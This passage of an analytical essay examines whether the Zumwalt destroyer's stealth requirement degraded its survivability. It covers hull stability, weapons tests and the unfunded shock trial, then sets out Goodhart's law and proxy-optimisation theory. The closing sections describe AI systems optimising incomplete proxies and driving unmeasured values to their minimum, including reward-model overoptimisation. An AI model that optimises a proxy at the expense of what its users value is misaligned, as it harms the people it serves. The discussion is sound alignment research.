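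Friedman's explanation is compatible with this. The payload determined how much space the ship needed, and stealth made the hull required to provide that space larger. The sources don't give each factor's share of the growth. O'Rourke raised the tumblehome hull's effect on size and cost as an open question for Congress.

According to Friedman's 2004 book on American destroyers, the Navy used to examine such questions before it settled the requirements. Policymakers drafted a list of what they wanted, and naval designers sketched a ship that met it. The policymakers often found the result outrageous, for instance because it was far too expensive. They then had to decide which requests they really cared about, and the designers tried again.

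Nobody drew the preliminary design of the Zumwalt that would have tested what meeting the requirements would involve. The sponsors justified each requirement separately in operational terms. They could argue, for example, that a given level of stealth would make the ship a certain percentage harder to detect. That might justify the stealth requirement on its own, but it doesn't show whether it is reasonable to combine it with two large guns, 80 missile cells and most of the vital equipment below the waterline in the same ship.

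Friedman wrote in 2006 that the Defense Department, which sits above the Navy, decided to do without an internal feasibility design. He could not tell whether the people who approved the project realised that they were asking for a destroyer of 14,000 to 17,000 tons. If they had seen a feasibility design, they might have accepted the size anyway, or asked whether less drastic stealth would do.

*DD 21*, by Lisiewski and Whitman, described a new approach in which industry would take over key responsibilities for the major trade-offs in design and lifetime cost. From 1998, two competing industry teams developed concepts for the ship and made trade-offs as they did so. But a contractor competing to satisfy a list of requirements is badly placed to tell the customer that the list is a mistake. The Navy's own concept designs of 2002 and 2003 did examine combinations of requirements, but they came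 late and, as far as O'Rourke could tell, did not change the hull.

The Navy was also losing the panel that used to challenge such lists. This panel of senior officials had advised on the design of new ships since 1900, and was known from the early 1980s as the Ship Characteristics Improvement Board. Its oversight weakened in the late 1990s, as work on the new destroyer began, and it became inactive in 2002. Robert Work, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, argued in 2007 that the board's decline was the main reason the Navy lost control of the ship's cost. He wrote that the joint requirements process that replaced the board had "no fiscal checks and balances".

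In July 2005 Admiral Michael Mullen, the Navy's new top officer, ordered a revival of the board. A former senior official who had worked at the Pentagon when the programme began then told a trade publication that nobody had properly examined what some of the requirements would cost, such as the one that the ship be silent and free of risk in minefields. Other people in the Navy questioned the admiral's quarters. Neither example concerns radar, which counts against the theory that one metric came to dominate the design. The lack of review let many requirements through, including stealth.

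### Judging the premise

The premise holds for the outside of the ship. Friedman, the programme office and the unbuilt designs all indicate that RCS was the reason for the hull's shape, and nothing in the public record suggests that the Navy seriously considered another shape once it had chosen this one. If the RCS limit was strict enough to exclude every flared hull, the hull would have had much the same shape whether designers were meeting the limit or minimising RCS.

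For the ship as a whole, the Navy probably held the radar signature to a requirement rather than making it as small as possible. It had other essential requirements, apparently including survivability, and made the ship larger to meet them all. It also accepted a larger radar echo when a cheaper arrangement of antennas still met the threshold. It is more accurate to say that the Navy set a demanding limit on RCS alongside several other demanding requirements, without first finding out what they would cost in combination.

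The classified figures could change this judgement. If they showed that the original design went well beyond even the RCS objective while the programme accepted the minimum number of missile cells, that would be good evidence that the designers had been maximising stealth, at least until the money ran short. If the design had passed the threshold by only a modest margin, there would be little evidence of maximisation beyond the ship's appearance.

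## Was survivability degraded, traded away or left untested?

DOT&E says it cannot determine how well the Zumwalt would survive an attack, and nobody has shown publicly that the ship is fragile. The designers knew that an inward-sloping hull could be less stable than a flared one and tested for this repeatedly, so any stability they gave up was a trade-off they understood. They had much less evidence about explosions and flooding. The Navy has not paid for the main test of the finished ship, and its computer models of battle damage do not match the ship as built.

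The second premise, that the ship's structural survivability suffered, could therefore mean three things. Engineers may knowingly accept less survivability to get more of another property, which is ordinary design. They may lose some survivability without noticing, which is the case the comparison with AI depends on. Or they may never test it, and people can easily mistake a missing test for evidence of a loss, especially when a ship looks as unusual as this one.

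### Why an inward-sloping hull can lose stability

When a ship leans, more of its low side goes underwater, and the extra buoyancy there pushes that side back up. For small angles, naval architects measure this tendency by the metacentric height, GM:

GM = KB + BM − KG

KB is the height above the keel of the centre of buoyancy, which is the middle of the underwater volume. KG is the height of the ship's centre of gravity. The larger GM is, the more strongly the ship returns to upright. BM depends on the waterplane, the slice through the hull at the surface of the sea:

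BM = *I* / *V*

Here *V* is the volume of water the ship displaces, and *I* measures how far the waterplane spreads from the centreline. For a rectangular waterplane of length *L* and beam (width) *B*, *I* = *LB*³ / 12. Because *I* depends on the cube of the beam, even a slightly narrower waterline noticeably reduces stability.

If a hull is 24 metres wide at the waterline and its sides slope inward by 10 degrees, sinking by one metre moves the waterline in by about 0.18 metres on each side. The beam shrinks to 23.65 metres, and its cube falls by about 4 percent. If the sides flared outward at the same angle, the beam would grow to 24.35 metres and its cube would rise by about 4 percent.

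Losing 4 percent of *I* can remove a much larger share of GM, because GM is a small difference between larger numbers. If BM is 6 metres and GM is 1.5 metres, losing 4 percent of BM removes 0.24 metres, or about a sixth of GM. This counts only the effect of the narrower waterline, and the other terms also change as a ship sinks.

Waves move the waterline up and down the hull every few seconds. Below its normal waterline a hull narrows toward the keel, especially near the ends, so a ship is narrower at the waterline where it sits over a trough. A flared ship makes up for this by being wider at the waterline inside a crest. A tumblehome ship is narrower there too, so its average GM in waves is lower than in calm water.

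GM also rises and falls as each wave passes, which can make a ship roll even when the waves come from straight ahead. This effect, called parametric roll, is most dangerous when the ship meets two waves in the time it takes to complete one natural roll. The ship can then have little stability each time it leans out and a lot each time it swings back, so every roll goes further than the last.

### What the Navy's engineers knew about the hull

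Navy researchers knew about the risk. Bassler, Peters and colleagues (2007) compared the two hull shapes in *Dynamic stability of flared and tumblehome hull forms in waves*, presented at a ship stability workshop in Hamburg. They found that the tumblehome hull was more likely to suffer a stability failure at a metacentric height (GM) that would be acceptable for the flared hull. Engineers using a rule of thumb learned from ordinary ships could therefore approve a tumblehome ship that was not safe enough.

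Christopher Bassler, who worked at the Navy's ship research centre at Carderock in Maryland, followed this with simulations in *Application of Parametric Roll Criteria to Naval Vessels* (2008). He used two research hulls that were identical below the waterline, each 154 metres long and displacing 8,790 tonnes. Above the waterline, one sloped inward and the other flared outward. He first applied a simple formula from guidance for container ships to predict the speed at which parametric roll would build up in waves as long as the ship. The average GM in each case can be calculated from the frequencies he reported.

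| Wave height (m) | Tumblehome: average GM (m) | Tumblehome: speed (knots) | Flared: average GM (m) | Flared: speed (knots) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 20.7 |
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 1.6 | 20.7 |
| 5.0 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| 7.5 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 24.3 |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 3.0, with waves from behind | 1.8 | 23.5 |

As the waves grow, the tumblehome hull loses most of its average GM, while the flared hull keeps its own. A lower GM makes a ship roll more slowly, so the tumblehome hull meets waves at the dangerous frequency at a lower speed. This is a problem because ships tend to slow down in heavy weather. GM also varies widely around these averages. In five-metre waves, moving the crest 50 metres along the tumblehome hull cut its GM from nearly two metres to less than a third of a metre.

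Bassler's fuller simulations gave a less one-sided result. With rudders but without bilge keels (the long fins that damp rolling), the tumblehome hull rolled to about 12 degrees in 3.2-metre waves, while the flared hull did not develop parametric roll. With nothing attached to either hull, the flared hull rolled further in those waves, to about 35 degrees compared with 16 for the tumblehome. In 11.5-metre waves, the tumblehome hull capsized and the flared hull rolled to 48 degrees. Bassler cautioned that the capsize might be an artifact of how the simulation started the waves. He also found that enough damping eliminated the roll. His hulls displaced only about half as much as the Zumwalt, so the figures show the effect of hull shape but cannot predict how the destroyer would behave.

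The Navy knew about this problem before it ordered the ships. GAO listed rough-water tests for March 2005, in addition to the capsizing tests on models. *Non-Linear Rolling of Ships in Large Sea Waves* (Vanden Berg, 2006), an ocean engineering thesis, contrasts the stealth of tumblehome hulls with their problematic behaviour at sea. Designers who know about this behaviour can compensate with a wider hull or a lower centre of gravity, which adds some size and weight. Stability is therefore a poor example of a property that went unmeasured while attention was on radar cross-section.

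### From model tests to storms

Many specialists doubted that the compensation was enough. Defense Industry Daily recounts a 2007 *Defense News* article that interviewed at least eight officers, engineers and analysts worried about the ship's stability. Ken Brower, a civilian naval architect, said, "It will capsize in a following sea at the wrong speed." The wave would also need a particular length and angle. Brower explained that a ship can lose sideways stability when waves from behind lift its stern out of the water, and that a tumblehome hull has no flare to bring it back upright.

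The Navy replied with its test results. Engineers had tested a 30-foot model, one-twentieth of the ship's length, in the equivalent of sea states 8 and 9, the highest on the scale. The Navy's standard requirement was stability in 100-knot winds, and the engineers had also modelled Hurricane Camille, a Category 5 storm of 1969. They had built and tested a 150-foot, quarter-scale steel hull. The Navy's technical authority, which is separate from the programme office, judged the design safe.

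The Navy tested the full-size ship for the same purpose more than a decade later. *Debate Over Navy’s Zumwalt Destroyer’s Seakeeping Abilities Doused After Rough Seas Tests* (Trevithick, 2021) describes two phases of trials. In October 2019, a team of Navy engineers measured the ship's motion, structural response and crew performance in sea states 2 to 4, with waves up to a little over eight feet. In October and November 2020, they took it into two storms, one off San Francisco and one near Ketchikan, Alaska. Buoys recorded waves between about 16 and 20 feet high, which put the second storm at the top of sea state 6. The ship stayed within all its critical motion limits.

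The ship's captain, Andrew Carlson, had already taken it through sea state 6 outside the formal trials. He told reporters he would rather be on it than on any other ship he had known. He said its roll was very short and took some getting used to, but it did not lean 15 degrees and leave the crew wondering whether it would come back, as the Navy's cruisers did. If he meant that the roll was quick, this is how a ship with a large metacentric height (GM) behaves.

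These trials are good evidence that the ship handles ordinary bad weather well, and they count against the more sweeping forecasts of 2007. They are weaker evidence about capsizing, because Brower warned about a rare combination of speed, heading and wavelength, and two storms cover only a few such combinations. Sea state 6 is also far milder than the conditions in which the Navy tested its model. A ship can roll gently in moderate waves and still have little reserve stability at large angles, so the evidence that the ship would not capsize in a hurricane comes mostly from the models. The trial team planned to recreate the storms in a wave basin at Carderock, which would at least show how well models predict the real ship's motion.

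### A flooded ship is a different ship

None of the storms tested the hull in the condition that matters most in battle, with a hole in it. Water inside a ship runs to the low side and tends to hold it down there. A partly filled compartment of length *l* and width *b* reduces GM by about

(*lb*³ / 12) / *V*

A ship of the Zumwalt's size displaces about 15,600 cubic metres of seawater. On such a ship, flooding one space 15 metres long and 20 metres wide would reduce GM by about 0.64 metres. Dividing the space down the middle would cut the loss to a quarter of that, but flooding on only one side would then make the ship list.

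The weight of the water also makes the ship sit lower. A flared hull becomes wider at the waterline as it sinks and recovers some of the lost stability, while a tumblehome hull becomes narrower there and loses more. In the earlier example, the difference between the two after one metre of sinkage was almost 9 percent of *I*. The slope of the sides therefore matters more to a damaged ship than to an intact one.

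Calculation alone does not reliably predict how a damaged ship will behave once it floods. *Experimental investigation on stability of intact and damaged combatant ship in beam sea* describes tests at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow on a 1/51-scale model of a warship hull other than the Zumwalt's. Floodwater behaves in a highly nonlinear way and interacts with the ship's motion, so experiments on physical models are among the best ways to assess a damaged ship. A trial of an intact ship involves no floodwater, so it cannot replace these experiments. Defense Industry Daily reported that the Navy's 2007 reply to its critics concerned wind and waves.

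The French and Russian navies built battleships with tumblehome hulls, and several of the Russian ones sank after gunfire damaged them at the Battle of Tsushima in 1905. But the Russian fleet also had poor shells, poor training and unhealthy crews, and the Japanese outmanoeuvred it. The Zumwalt's designers also had another century of knowledge about dividing a hull into watertight compartments. Tsushima is therefore a reason to test a damaged tumblehome hull carefully, but it is little evidence of how the Zumwalt's would perform.

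### Missiles, fragments and fire

The programme tested parts of the ship against weapons, and in May 2004 a test of the missile launchers caused an immense explosion. To improve survivability, the Zumwalt carries its launchers along the edges of the ship, whereas older warships group them near the centreline. Each launcher sits in an enclosure whose outer wall should break first if the missiles inside explode, directing the blast out to sea and away from the crew. In the test, engineers detonated a stand-in for an enemy missile among the kinds of missile the ship would carry. Shrapnel pierced the walls meant to protect the ship and the neighbouring launchers, and the explosion severely damaged the test article.

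GAO's 2005 letter to Congress lists three technical parameters for this launcher: the speed at which a dividing wall would strike the missiles next door, the blast pressure reaching them, and how quickly the launcher could fire. GAO recorded the pressure limit as demonstrated. None of the parameters covered shrapnel, which went through the walls when the programme blew up a realistic target. The programme learned from that test that its measures of a safe explosion omitted one of the main ways an explosion spreads.

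Engineers discovered the mistake, which was unrelated to radar, twelve years before the first ship entered service. They proposed lining the enclosures with Kevlar or a similar material and adding steel bracing, tested the changes on components, and scheduled a repeat of the full test for June 2005. The repeat pushed a planned test of an eight-cell launcher into the next phase of the contract, so the programme arranged a smaller test with four cells. This was far from an unnoticed loss, because a test exposed the weakness and engineers proposed a redesign to address it, but GAO was writing before the repeat test.

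The automatic firefighting system did better. Its sensors, valves and nozzles respond to damage without waiting for a crew, which the programme needed because the ship would carry so few people. On the *Peterson*, a retired destroyer that the Navy used for tests, the system detected damage from weapons and controlled the fires. Further trials on another test ship, the *Shadwell*, imitated particular spaces on the new destroyer. Navy officials cautioned that the yards might not install the same parts used in those trials, so it was unclear how far the results would apply to the final design.

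The deckhouse best supports the idea that radar came first. Its contractor, Northrop Grumman, was building one large test piece for radar and antenna measurements and another for fire and underwater explosion tests. By June 2005 the radar piece was nearly complete. Northrop Grumman had stopped work on the fire and shock piece, and the programme had postponed its tests until after the critical design review, when the Navy would judge whether the design was ready to build. Engineers would therefore have radar measurements while they could still change the design cheaply, but they would have to rely only on analysis for fire and shock.

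The reasons for the delay were mostly practical. The contractor had trouble designing the joints between composite panels. The Navy relaxed a requirement that the structure survive the shock test undamaged, having decided that this was too strict because the rest of the ship did not have to meet it. The shock-testing facilities were not available until 2006. Engineers also needed more time to study the material's strength, the toxicity of its smoke and how well it would bond to a steel hull. The order of the tests gave the radar results more chance to influence the design, although in GAO's account nobody cancelled the fire and shock tests to protect the radar programme.

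Weight conflicted more directly with protection. The deckhouse was exceeding its weight limit, so the programme changed its protection against flying fragments and the power and cooling equipment for the radars. GAO did not report how much protection the ship lost, or whether a lighter arrangement might stop fragments equally well. The changes look like a knowing compromise between protection and weight. The radar requirement could have contributed indirectly by making other parts of the deckhouse heavier, but the letter does not establish that.

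The finished ship does have armour around its magazines and other vital spaces, equipment designed to resist shock, and fire nozzles that the crew can steer remotely, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2016. These features show that the designers worked on helping the ship survive a hit, but not how well the features would work together after one.

### The shock trial that keeps moving

An underwater explosion can disable a ship without making a hole in it. The shock shakes the whole ship, breaking pipes, throwing switches and knocking equipment off its mountings. To test for this, the Navy normally shocks individual pieces of equipment (component shock qualification) and then holds a shock trial of the whole ship.

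The Zumwalt has to keep all of its essential functions running after an underwater explosion. The Navy had promised to test the ship's components before installing any of them on the first ship, but it spent the money on other things, and the yards installed equipment that nobody had qualified. In its report for fiscal year 2013, DOT&E noted that the qualification programme still had no funding, a complaint it had first made in 2009 or earlier. By 2016 the Navy was asking for funds for a smaller programme, focused on equipment that had to survive the shock trial to keep the crew safe. It was unclear how much of the equipment needed for combat would be included.

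The Navy also sought to delay the full trial, asking in September 2014 to move it from the first ship to the third. DOT&E refused, but reported the following year that the Navy had removed the funding anyway. In October 2015 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy to hold the trial before any ship of the class deployed, and the Navy then scheduled it for fiscal year 2020. The Navy missed that date, and USS *Zumwalt* first deployed in the summer of 2022 without the trial, which still had no funding three years later.

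DOT&E argues for the trial because shock trials on other ships have routinely revealed weaknesses in essential systems that component tests, analysis and computer models missed. The Zumwalt also has more untried equipment than most ships, including its electric power system, shared computing network and launchers, none of which had been through shock on an earlier class. Its small crew relies heavily on automation and may struggle to make repairs afterwards. Because the Navy had cut back the component tests, the trial became the only source of comprehensive data on whether essential systems would keep working.

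If shock trials usually find problems, a ship that has never had one probably has problems that nobody knows about. This is the best argument that the Zumwalt is weaker than it appears on paper. It suggests that the Navy has left faults undiscovered, but it gives little reason to blame the radar requirement for them, because the same reasoning applies to a conventional destroyer before its trial.

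### Models of a ship that no longer exists

Computer models can cover attacks too destructive to stage, and the Navy planned to use them for its final report on the ship's vulnerability, which it expected to finish in fiscal year 2016. In April 2015 it warned DOT&E of delays. The model of the whole ship's structure under an underwater explosion had problems, and new software for explosions in the air would not run inside the larger simulation. The Navy decided to go back to its existing tools. Its own 2005 assessment had found that those tools had significant limitations, including that they could not determine several quantities accurately enough.

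The Navy meanwhile dropped one radar, fitted smaller close-in guns than planned and began the missile refit. A model of the earlier design may have the wrong weights, cable runs and explosive stores in the compartments where a hit would matter. DOT&E's *DDG 1000*, the entry in its fiscal year 2022 report, stated that the office could not assess the ship's vulnerability without validated models of the ship as built. The Navy said it did not intend to update its models.

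The Navy completed the final vulnerability report in fiscal year 2025, about nine years later than planned. DOT&E found that the Navy had neither updated the models behind the report nor formally checked that they were accurate enough for this use, so nobody can confirm whether the findings are right. DOT&E concluded that the survivability of the class "cannot be determined" until the Navy updates the models and holds a shock trial.

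The nearest thing to evidence of an unnoticed loss comes from tests aboard USS *Michael Monsoor* in 2022. Engineers studied how the ship's systems recovered from failures and how well the crew could control damage, and found that some equipment responded in previously unknown ways. DOT&E valued what the tests showed about how software and connected systems behave in the abnormal conditions that battle damage can cause, but installation and maintenance were still under way, so the tests were too limited to settle the main questions. DOT&E did not publicly describe the responses or connect them with the shape of the hull.

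The Navy did test some kinds of survivability, but it has far better evidence about whether the class can avoid a missile hit than about what happens after one. In October 2021 it collected data on the class's ability to evade torpedoes. In December 2023 it held four live-fire tests of air defence, and DOT&E judged the data adequate to demonstrate that the class can defeat raids by anti-ship cruise missiles in representative scenarios. Earlier tests had revealed limits on the class's performance against air attack. In May 2025 the Navy completed simulations of a wider range of attacks by missiles and aircraft.

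### Budget, schedule and the ships' first deployments

The Navy told DOT&E in fiscal year 2024, and again in 2025, that it had left the damage models out of date because it lacked money and time. DOT&E's reports describe the missing funds and changed plans for the shock trial, but they don't give the Navy's reason for not holding it. Cost is a plausible reason, because a trial on one ship in a class of 32 can lead to repairs on all the others, while here only three ships would benefit.

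The Navy also put operations ahead of testing. It began initial operational tests in October 2021 and deployed USS *Zumwalt* before finishing them. In March 2025, USS *Michael Monsoor* deployed with several tests unfinished. It had launched a Tomahawk cruise missile in the main strike test, but communication problems kept it from meeting the secondary objectives. DOT&E now expects initial testing to continue into fiscal year 2027, aboard USS *Zumwalt*.

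The pattern fits one part of the radar story, since the Navy finished its radar cross-section tests on USS *Zumwalt* without knowing how the ship would withstand an explosion. But a shock trial, unlike a radar measurement, puts expensive equipment at risk and takes a ship out of service. The Navy also tested the ship in storms and against missiles. Its choices seem to reflect a preference for tests that were affordable, or that it needed before it could use the ship, more than a fixation on stealth.

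DOT&E planned a classified interim assessment for fiscal year 2026 that would cover survivability wherever data existed, so a better answer may come, but it might not be public. DOT&E recommends holding the shock trial after the missile refit and the remaining equipment tests. It would also accept another method of assessing shock if the Navy planned and funded an adequate one. In the meantime, it has asked the Navy in every annual report since 2022 to document the risk that the missing shock tests pose to the people aboard.

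## How optimising a proxy can harm what is not measured

Optimising a proxy is most likely to harm an unmeasured property when both draw on the same limited resource and nobody protects the unmeasured one. On a warship, a low radar cross-section (RCS) and resistance to damage could compete for weight, space, money and testing. But the public record does not show that the Zumwalt's designers accepted less resistance to damage in order to lower its RCS, and budget cuts explain the missing tests better than the RCS requirement does. The third premise, that pursuing a low RCS made the ship less survivable, is plausible but unproven.

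### Goodhart's remark and four ways a proxy can fail

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting money supply targets to try to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Radix UK's *Big data* reports that he has since called this "a throwaway line in a speech". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

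Other events could also have broken the relationships. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a blog about central banking, mentions the oil shock and a boom and bust in property. But the breakdowns seemed worse for the measures that central banks had targeted than for other measures, which gave Goodhart some reason to blame the targets and not just the troubled economy.

Both wordings describe a measure becoming less informative, which is different from harm to the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) similarly defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds. In the models below, *G* is the goal and *M* is the measure.

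The regressional kind follows from *M* = *G* + noise. Suppose engineers calculate the RCS of 20 hull designs, with some error each time, and pick the lowest. The winner probably owes part of its lead to an error that made its calculated RCS too low, so its real echo will be stronger than calculated. It is still likely to be one of the better designs. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

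In the extremal kind, the relationship between proxy and goal that holds over the ordinary range changes outside it. One model is *G* = *M* + *x* up to some value of *M*, and *G* = *M* + *y* beyond it, where *x* and *y* differ. In the Navy's hull research, for example, a metacentric height that was acceptable for a flared hull left a tumblehome hull more likely to suffer a stability failure. The proxy there was metacentric height, not RCS, and the engineers noticed the problem.

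A causal Goodhart effect occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure, *M*, and the goal, *G*. In the simplest model, someone sets *M* to a chosen value and *G* stays the same, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Sloping a ship's sides is different, because it does make the ship harder for radar to find.

The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals. If a regulator rewards *M*, the agent adds *M* to its existing goal and may find another factor *Y* that raises *M* without raising *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The help-line operators who transferred difficult callers did much the same thing.

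### When a high score is mostly error

A regressional effect can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how often the measure is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure *M* as the sum of the goal *G* and an error *ξ*. They examine how *G* changes as candidates are selected more strictly for high *M*. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

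Whether stricter selection on the metric *M* keeps improving the goal *G* depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. If *G* and the errors both follow a normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare. The correlation between *M* and *G* among the top candidates fades very slowly, and stricter selection keeps improving *G*. If *G* has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, *G* improves for a while and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *G* can rise and then fall, so that further selection does harm.

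*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If the error has the heavier tail, a candidate with a very high score therefore probably has an extreme error and an ordinary value of *G*.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a bounded goal and a power-law error, extreme selection erases the earlier gains but does no further harm, because the expected goal returns to its level without selection. For the result to be worse than no selection, the error has to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the thickest error tails, and the expected goal then falls without limit.

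A high correlation offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, choosing more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even when *M* and *G* have a correlation of 0.99. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the best setting achieved 56,539 on the true goal, while the setting with the highest measured score achieved only 986.

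Tail thickness alone doesn't determine how harmful optimisation is when the error and the goal are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that they are independent. Normal distributions remain benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. But in one heavy-tailed example, where large errors go with low values of the goal, the expected value of the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. It shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1) as the minimum score *m* rises, where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Raising the minimum score tenfold would divide the expected value by 100 if *b* were 3, and by 1,000 if *b* were 4.

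These results have little bearing on the Zumwalt's hull. The Navy compared a small number of designs, not 100,000, and engineers could check the radar echo on scale models and later on the ship itself. If stealth made the ship worse at taking damage, the more likely reason is that stealth used up a resource also needed to withstand damage.

### Effort moves to the rewarded task

Optimising a measure can harm an unmeasured property even if the measure is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. In one case, the worker has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention the worker gives, not on how it is divided. If the employer pays a fixed wage plus any bonus for measured results, the worker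 gives all their attention to the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a builder working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder completely neglects the unmeasured part. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. This works because, in the model, builders will work some hours without a bonus and don't mind how they divide them between the measured and unmeasured parts, so the owner can ask for a sensible division.

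The argument depends on the tasks competing. In a more general version, where *B*₁ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort and *B*₂ the value of a little more measured effort, the best bonus rate for a task that the employer can measure exactly is

*α* = *B*₂ − *kB*₁

Here *k* is the unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour on radar work took half an hour away from damage resistance, and both kinds of work were equally valuable, the bonus should be half the value of the radar work. If the two tasks helped each other, *k* would be negative and the bonus should be higher than the value of the radar work. A programme that rewards stealth therefore harms damage resistance only if work on stealth takes effort away from it.

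Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. The Pentagon has done something similar by having DOT&E judge survivability independently of the Navy. But DOT&E does not control the Navy's spending and could not stop the Navy from removing the money for the shock trial.

### Dividing 100 units

The same proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose a designer divides 100 units of resources between a measured attribute *x*, such as stealth, and an unmeasured attribute *y*, such as toughness, and the ship's value is √(*xy*).

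| Measured attribute *x* | Unmeasured attribute *y* | Value √(*xy*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 35 | 65 | 48 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 75 | 25 | 43 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to *x* = 50, stealth and value rise together. Somebody who had only seen ships in that range would consider stealth an excellent guide to value and have no reason to stop increasing it. Beyond 50, every extra unit of stealth makes the ship worse, and a designer who maximises *x* gets a worthless ship.

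A designer who must reach *x* ≥ 60 and then maximises value chooses *x* = 60 and *y* = 40. The ship is worth about 49, almost as much as the best possible design. With a threshold of 90, the designer's best ship is worth 30. A moderate requirement therefore does much less damage than open-ended maximisation, but someone has to know about *y* to tell whether a requirement is moderate.

More resources can also remove the conflict. With 120 units and the same threshold of 60, the designer can give 60 to each attribute and get a value of 60. The Navy did something like this by accepting a larger and more expensive ship.

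The square root makes toughness indispensable. If the value were the sum of stealth and toughness, *x* + *y*, every division between them would be worth 100 and concentrating on stealth would do no harm. A real warship falls somewhere between these cases, because stealth can make up for some fragility against radar-guided weapons but not against a mine that doesn't use radar.

### The theorem about omitted attributes

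Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by *L* attributes, and a person prefers more of each. The attributes share a resource limit, written *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for a state of the world *s*, where *C* increases with every attribute. Once the limit binds, increasing one attribute means reducing another. An AI system optimises a proxy that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. Each attribute has a minimum value.

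If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the earlier state could not have been the best one.

The floor might be acceptable, so ending there need not be a disaster. A second theorem gives two conditions for arbitrarily bad results. First, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Second, for any level of value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level must form a compact set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Under these conditions, the harm eventually occurs regardless of which attributes are omitted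 or how the proxy is optimised.

The model is illustrated with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Giving each attribute 5 produces a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall no lower than zero, maximising the proxy sets the first two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

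If the system can hold constant the attributes that a suitably chosen proxy leaves out, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. People can also change the proxy as circumstances change, so that it always covers what matters most. Both remedies require someone to know what is happening to the omitted attributes.

A formal survivability requirement would set a minimum for the Zumwalt's toughness. The theorem would then predict that designers reduce toughness only to that minimum, not that they produce a fragile ship. Navy briefings suggest that such requirements existed. But a minimum protects an attribute only if somebody can tell when a design falls below it, which is hard without the missing tests.

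### What exactly goes wrong with proxies

The philosopher Sven Neth examines this theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Neth accepts that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum values but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why this is bad.

One problem is that compactness can hold without any harm occurring. In Neth's example, value is the sum of two features, neither of which can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Maximising *x* leads to a value of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each (a value of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a value of 4). Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

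Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce a best possible state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and any feasible state in which it reached the floor would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

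"Loss of survivability" could mean that the Zumwalt is less survivable than the best destroyer the Navy could have built for the same money, or that it is less survivable than the destroyers the Navy already had. Neth calls the first an ideal proxy loss and the second an actual proxy loss. In the example with 100 units, a designer who starts at *x* = 5 and stops at *x* = 90 raises the value from about 22 to 30. The ship is better than before but still 20 short of the best design. Showing that a conventional hull could have been tougher would therefore not show that the Zumwalt is more fragile than an Arleigh Burke.

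Neth's results concern the long run, so they do not predict how soon a proxy will start to do harm. Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in experiments with the models that score AI systems' answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law, under which an imperfect proxy can still improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are constrained enough.

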